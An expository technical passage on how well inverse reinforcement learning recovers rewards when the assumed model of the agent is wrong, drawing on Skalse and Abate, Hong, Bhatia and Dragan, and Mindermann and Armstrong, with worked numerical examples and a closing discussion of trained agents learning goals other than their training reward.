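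Even the optimal-policy guarantee can fail if the observer has only a short list of candidate rewards. In the same two states, under a Boltzmann-rational likelihood with β = 20, the true reward makes random errors in the large-gap state extremely unlikely, and its average log-loss is 1.99 nats for one decision in each state. A rival reward that has a gap of 0.18 in that state and puts a wrong action ahead by 0.01 in the other has a log-loss of only 1.78. After 100 visits to each state, the observer would typically favour the rival by about a billion to 1, although the rival's optimal policy is wrong in one of the two states. If the rewards were unrestricted, a third candidate would fit better than both.

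Inference from a soft-optimal agent can fail both standards when the observer assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational. With α = 0.2 and A-best as the reward, the agent takes door B 71% of the time, and an observer using β = 5 infers that B is better by 0.18, although it is worse by 0.1. The agent prefers B whenever α exceeds 0.1/log 4, or about 0.072. Below that value it prefers A, so the observer infers the correct optimal policy.

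Assuming a soft-optimal agent when the agent is Boltzmann-rational is just as harmful as the opposite mistake. Suppose A gives 0.8, B leads to the hall, and each hall door gives 0.9. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5 takes B 62% of the time. An observer who assumes a soft-optimal agent with α = 0.2 expects an entropy bonus of 0.28 for entering the hall. That bonus alone would make the agent take B more often than it does, so the observer infers that A gives 0.18 more reward than each hall door, when it actually gives 0.1 less.

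### DQN, PPO and language models

A DQN agent meets the optimal-policy standard only if its network's highest-valued action is the best one in every state. Inference with a Boltzmann-rational likelihood treats each error in the network's ranking as a preference. It does the same with ties, because a network almost always rates one of two equally good actions slightly higher.

A wrong likelihood does limited harm within the training environment. The optimal policy for the inferred reward always takes the agent's most likely action, so it earns exactly what the agent would earn with its exploration switched off. If that is 99% of the available reward, a new agent that optimises the inferred reward will also get 99%. But an observer who wanted only to match the old agent's performance could have copied it. People usually infer a reward to predict behaviour in other environments, and Skalse and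 Abate show that none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies after a change in the dynamics or the discount factor, even when the model is correct. Changing where episodes start does not cause this problem.

An agent with all its noise switched off gives some actions zero probability, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible inference algorithms to treat those probabilities as small but positive, in which case the same conclusions should hold.

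A PPO agent can prefer the wrong action even when training has fully converged. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, and action B leads to a hall with four doors, one giving 1.05 and the others 0.5. B is optimal, but at the fixed point of the one-step entropy bonus with α = 0.2, the agent takes the best door only 84% of the time. This lowers the hall's value to 0.96, so the agent chooses A 55% of the time. From this behavior, a Boltzmann-rational likelihood infers the wrong optimal policy, while the self-consistent variant infers the right one.

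A PPO agent stopped before convergence usually fails the ranking standard too, because how concentrated its policy is in each state depends on how often it visited that state. The theorem allows only a single β, which can't fit that variation.

For language models, a softmax without the reference term fails the optimal-policy standard whenever the reference model's probabilities outweigh the reward, as in the model that gave the worse of two answers 55% of the time. If the observer includes the reference term but uses the wrong λ, the inferred reward is wrong only in scale, provided the model has reached its optimum.

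### Small errors with large effects

Both standards treat small and large errors alike. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces them with a distance between rewards. To calculate it, one removes the parts of each reward that come from potential shaping or from moving reward between outcomes, scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. A small distance also limits how much reward an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

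Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. By their formula, it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a serious error.

One can prove that under any continuous model, including the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can reverse the inferred reward. For example, an agent with β = 5 that values one of two actions more by 0.001 takes it 50.125% of the time. If it valued the other action more by the same amount, it would take the first 49.875% of the time. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in the policy can therefore lead to inferring the opposite reward.

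One objection is that few agents are this indifferent. In a later paper, Skalse and Abate concede that their proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. They had already shown that requiring a minimum reward size doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can still be nearly the same for every action, such as 1 for each action plus an extra 0.001 for one of them. The minimum has to apply to the part of the reward that affects how policies rank.

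For trained agents, the more realistic danger is the opposite extreme, where the policy is nearly deterministic. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 99% of the time in each of two states. The inferred reward gap between the actions is then 4.6/β in both states. Raising the probability to 99.9999% in one state changes the policy by less than one percentage point, but it increases the inferred gap there to 13.8/β. The inferred rewards before and after this change are 0.23 apart, although the same actions are best under both.

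An observer can rule out both extremes by setting a lower and an upper limit on the part of the reward that matters. In a finite environment, a small enough change in the policy then produces only a small change in the reward inferred with a softmax likelihood. How small the policy change must be depends on the limits and the environment.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate also prove that if the observer's discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, none of the three models can guarantee an inferred reward within 0.5 of the true one. They explain this with a three-state world, where an agent can go straight from the start to the end or stop at a middle state on the way. Suppose the direct route is better by 0.5. Now add 99 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the value of the detour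 stays the same, because 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. With γ = 0.98, it rises by 99 − 98 = 1, which makes the detour the better route.

The agent with γ = 0.99 behaves identically under both rewards, so the observer infers the same reward in either case. But under γ = 0.98 the optimal route differs between the two rewards, so the inference must be wrong for at least one of them.

This example needs rewards of about 100 to hide a difference of 0.5. The risk is smaller for an observer with good reason to rule out large rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate note that in the extreme case, where only one transition gives any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

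A wrong assumption about the dynamics causes a similar problem. In a grid from the 2024 paper, the agent's moves are slippery, so choosing "right" takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing up or down, so they lead to the same behaviour. An observer who thinks that moves are reliable would expect the agent to choose right under the first reward and left under the second.

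Rewards that depend only on the state and the chosen action exclude this pair. Part of the problem remains, because potential shaping depends on the average of Φ over the next states, and the observer will get that average wrong.

These theorems cover the worst case, so a single troublesome pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest a less strict version, in which the true reward belongs to some set with 95% probability and the observer searches only that set. Any guarantee that holds within the set then holds overall with at least 95% probability. An observer of a trained agent can often avoid the problem by taking γ from the training configuration and the dynamics from the simulator, but someone studying human behaviour has neither source.

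### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and assume that exactly one value of θ fits the behaviour best, which the observer finds by maximum likelihood. They measure the model's error by how poorly it fits the agent's policy under the true reward.

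Their first result is still a reason for caution. With continuous actions, for any record of behaviour, they can construct an agent that differs very little from the assumed model but causes a large error in the inferred θ. In their example, an agent chooses a number between 0 and 1. Low values of θ favour numbers near 0, and high values favour numbers near 1. The agent follows the assumed softmax, except that when θ is almost 0 it multiplies the probability of a tiny interval around 1 by a billion. An observer who sees this agent choose 1 infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0.

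If the interval has a width of 10⁻¹², the misfit is only about 0.006 nats. But the agent then chooses a number in that interval less than once in a thousand decisions, so an observer would be very unlikely to record actions there. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial, since it places the bias at exactly the recorded actions.

Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The expected error then satisfies

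‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × misfit

where θ̂ is the inferred value and θ* the true one. With unlimited data, the bound takes two steps. If θ̂ lies a distance d from θ*, the curvature means that it must predict the agent better than θ* does, by at least cd²/2 nats per decision. But no model can predict the agent better than the agent's own policy does, so the improvement can't exceed the misfit.

Hong and colleagues assume concavity for both the agent and the model, but the argument here requires it only for the model. This helps with epsilon-greedy agents, whose action probabilities jump when two actions swap ranks. The bound is on the squared error in θ, so halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the misfit to a quarter.

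The bound is useful only if c isn't too small. For a softmax over two actions with β = 5, the curvature with respect to the gap is 25p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. If p is at most 80% under the candidate rewards, c is 4, and a misfit of 0.01 nats limits the error in the gap to 0.07. If p can reach 99.99%, c falls to 0.0025 and the limit rises to 2.8, larger than any gap under consideration.

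Concavity can also fail in ordinary problems with several steps. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3-by-3 grid, where going up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or above 6, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the agent go up could infer a value in either range.

They also bound the misfit that a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can cause, for soft-optimal policies with α = 1. For the discount factor, the bound is

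2kR_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where k is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this is 400 nats per decision, far too high to be informative. The bound does establish that the misfit goes to zero as the discount factors converge.

### What the experiments tested

Hong and colleagues tested these results in three 8-by-4 grids. An agent could reach a distant goal worth 3, settle for a nearer square worth 1, or get stuck in lava worth 0. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer knew everything except the value of the distant goal, which it inferred by choosing among 64 values between 1 and 4. The simulated agents either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. The misfit and the error in the inferred value both increased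 as these biases grew, and small misfits never produced large errors.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. The observer's model was a network trained by soft actor-critic with α = 1. It took the pad's position as an input, so it could supply action probabilities for any of 32 candidate positions. Some of the observed agents misjudged the power of their engines. Others were trained in the same way as the model but stopped early, and these are among the most relevant test cases for an observer of trained agents. Averaged over ten datasets of 10,000 observations each, the error in the inferred position again rose with the misfit, without sudden jumps.

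Hong and colleagues also collected play from ten people and trained a network to imitate it. As they mixed more of this network into the observer's model, the inferred position became more accurate.

Using a trained network as the likelihood is worth copying because it reproduces the algorithm's approximations without the observer having to write a formula for them. But it is practical only when a few numbers are enough to specify any candidate reward, since the network has to learn how to act under each one.

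Having only one unknown number also limits what the experiments can show, because it leaves little room for a different goal to produce the same behaviour through potential shaping. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a unique best reward for this reason. They also point out that two rewards can be close in ordinary distance and still rank policies in opposite order, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong concavity holds. The two groups' results are compatible, because a slightly wrong likelihood does limited harm when the observer knows the form of the reward and only has to estimate a few numbers, but can do much more when any reward is possible.

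### Behaviour alone can't separate a goal from a planning method

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), consider an observer who starts without a model of the agent and tries to learn it together with the reward. They call the model a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Any policy is then compatible with any reward, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

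A preference for simple explanations doesn't rescue the observer. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together, and give three explanations that work for any deterministic policy:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces this policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each state, and its planner maximises immediate reward.
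- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it does, and its planner minimises immediate reward.

Each explanation needs little more than a description of the policy. Any correct explanation must also contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than these. It will probably be longer, because it has to describe a realistic planner with its particular biases. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived language could encode the correct explanation in very few symbols.

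Behaviour also can't distinguish a planner and reward from the same pair with both reversed. An agent that always takes door A could be maximising a reward that ranks A best or minimising the negative of that reward, and the two descriptions are almost equally long. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere. The observer has to assume something the behaviour doesn't show, such as that the agent is at least trying to get what it wants.

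### How far the training code helps

For a trained agent, the training code provides much of the information that Mindermann and Armstrong's observer lacks. It shows that training raised the probability of actions that led to more reward, which rules out the reversed explanation unless someone made a sign error. It also specifies the discount factor, the entropy bonus and the exploration rule.

However, the code describes how a training reward shapes a network, and the network may have learned to pursue something other than that reward. Suppose door A was red and on the left in every training episode, and the agent learned to take it. It might have learned to go to the red door or to go left. The code, the training reward and the behaviour in training are the same in both cases, so even a likelihood that perfectly describes the algorithm can't distinguish between the two goals.

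A likelihood derived from the training algorithm is well suited to inferring which reward the developers used. To infer what the agent will pursue in new situations, the observer needs to see it act where the candidate goals recommend different actions, such as when a red door is on the right. The training algorithm provides little information about how the network will act there, because no update ever rewarded or discouraged its choices in those states. Ten different layouts are better evidence than ten trips through the same one, because a fixed network can repeat its mistakes.

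The observer can measure much of this uncertainty by training new agents on known rewards, as when calibrating β, and comparing the reward inferred from each agent's behaviour with the true one. This gives the typical error for rewards the observer considers plausible, whereas the theorems give only the worst case. If the test includes altered environments, the observer can also see how often agents trained with this code learn a goal that differs from their training reward.
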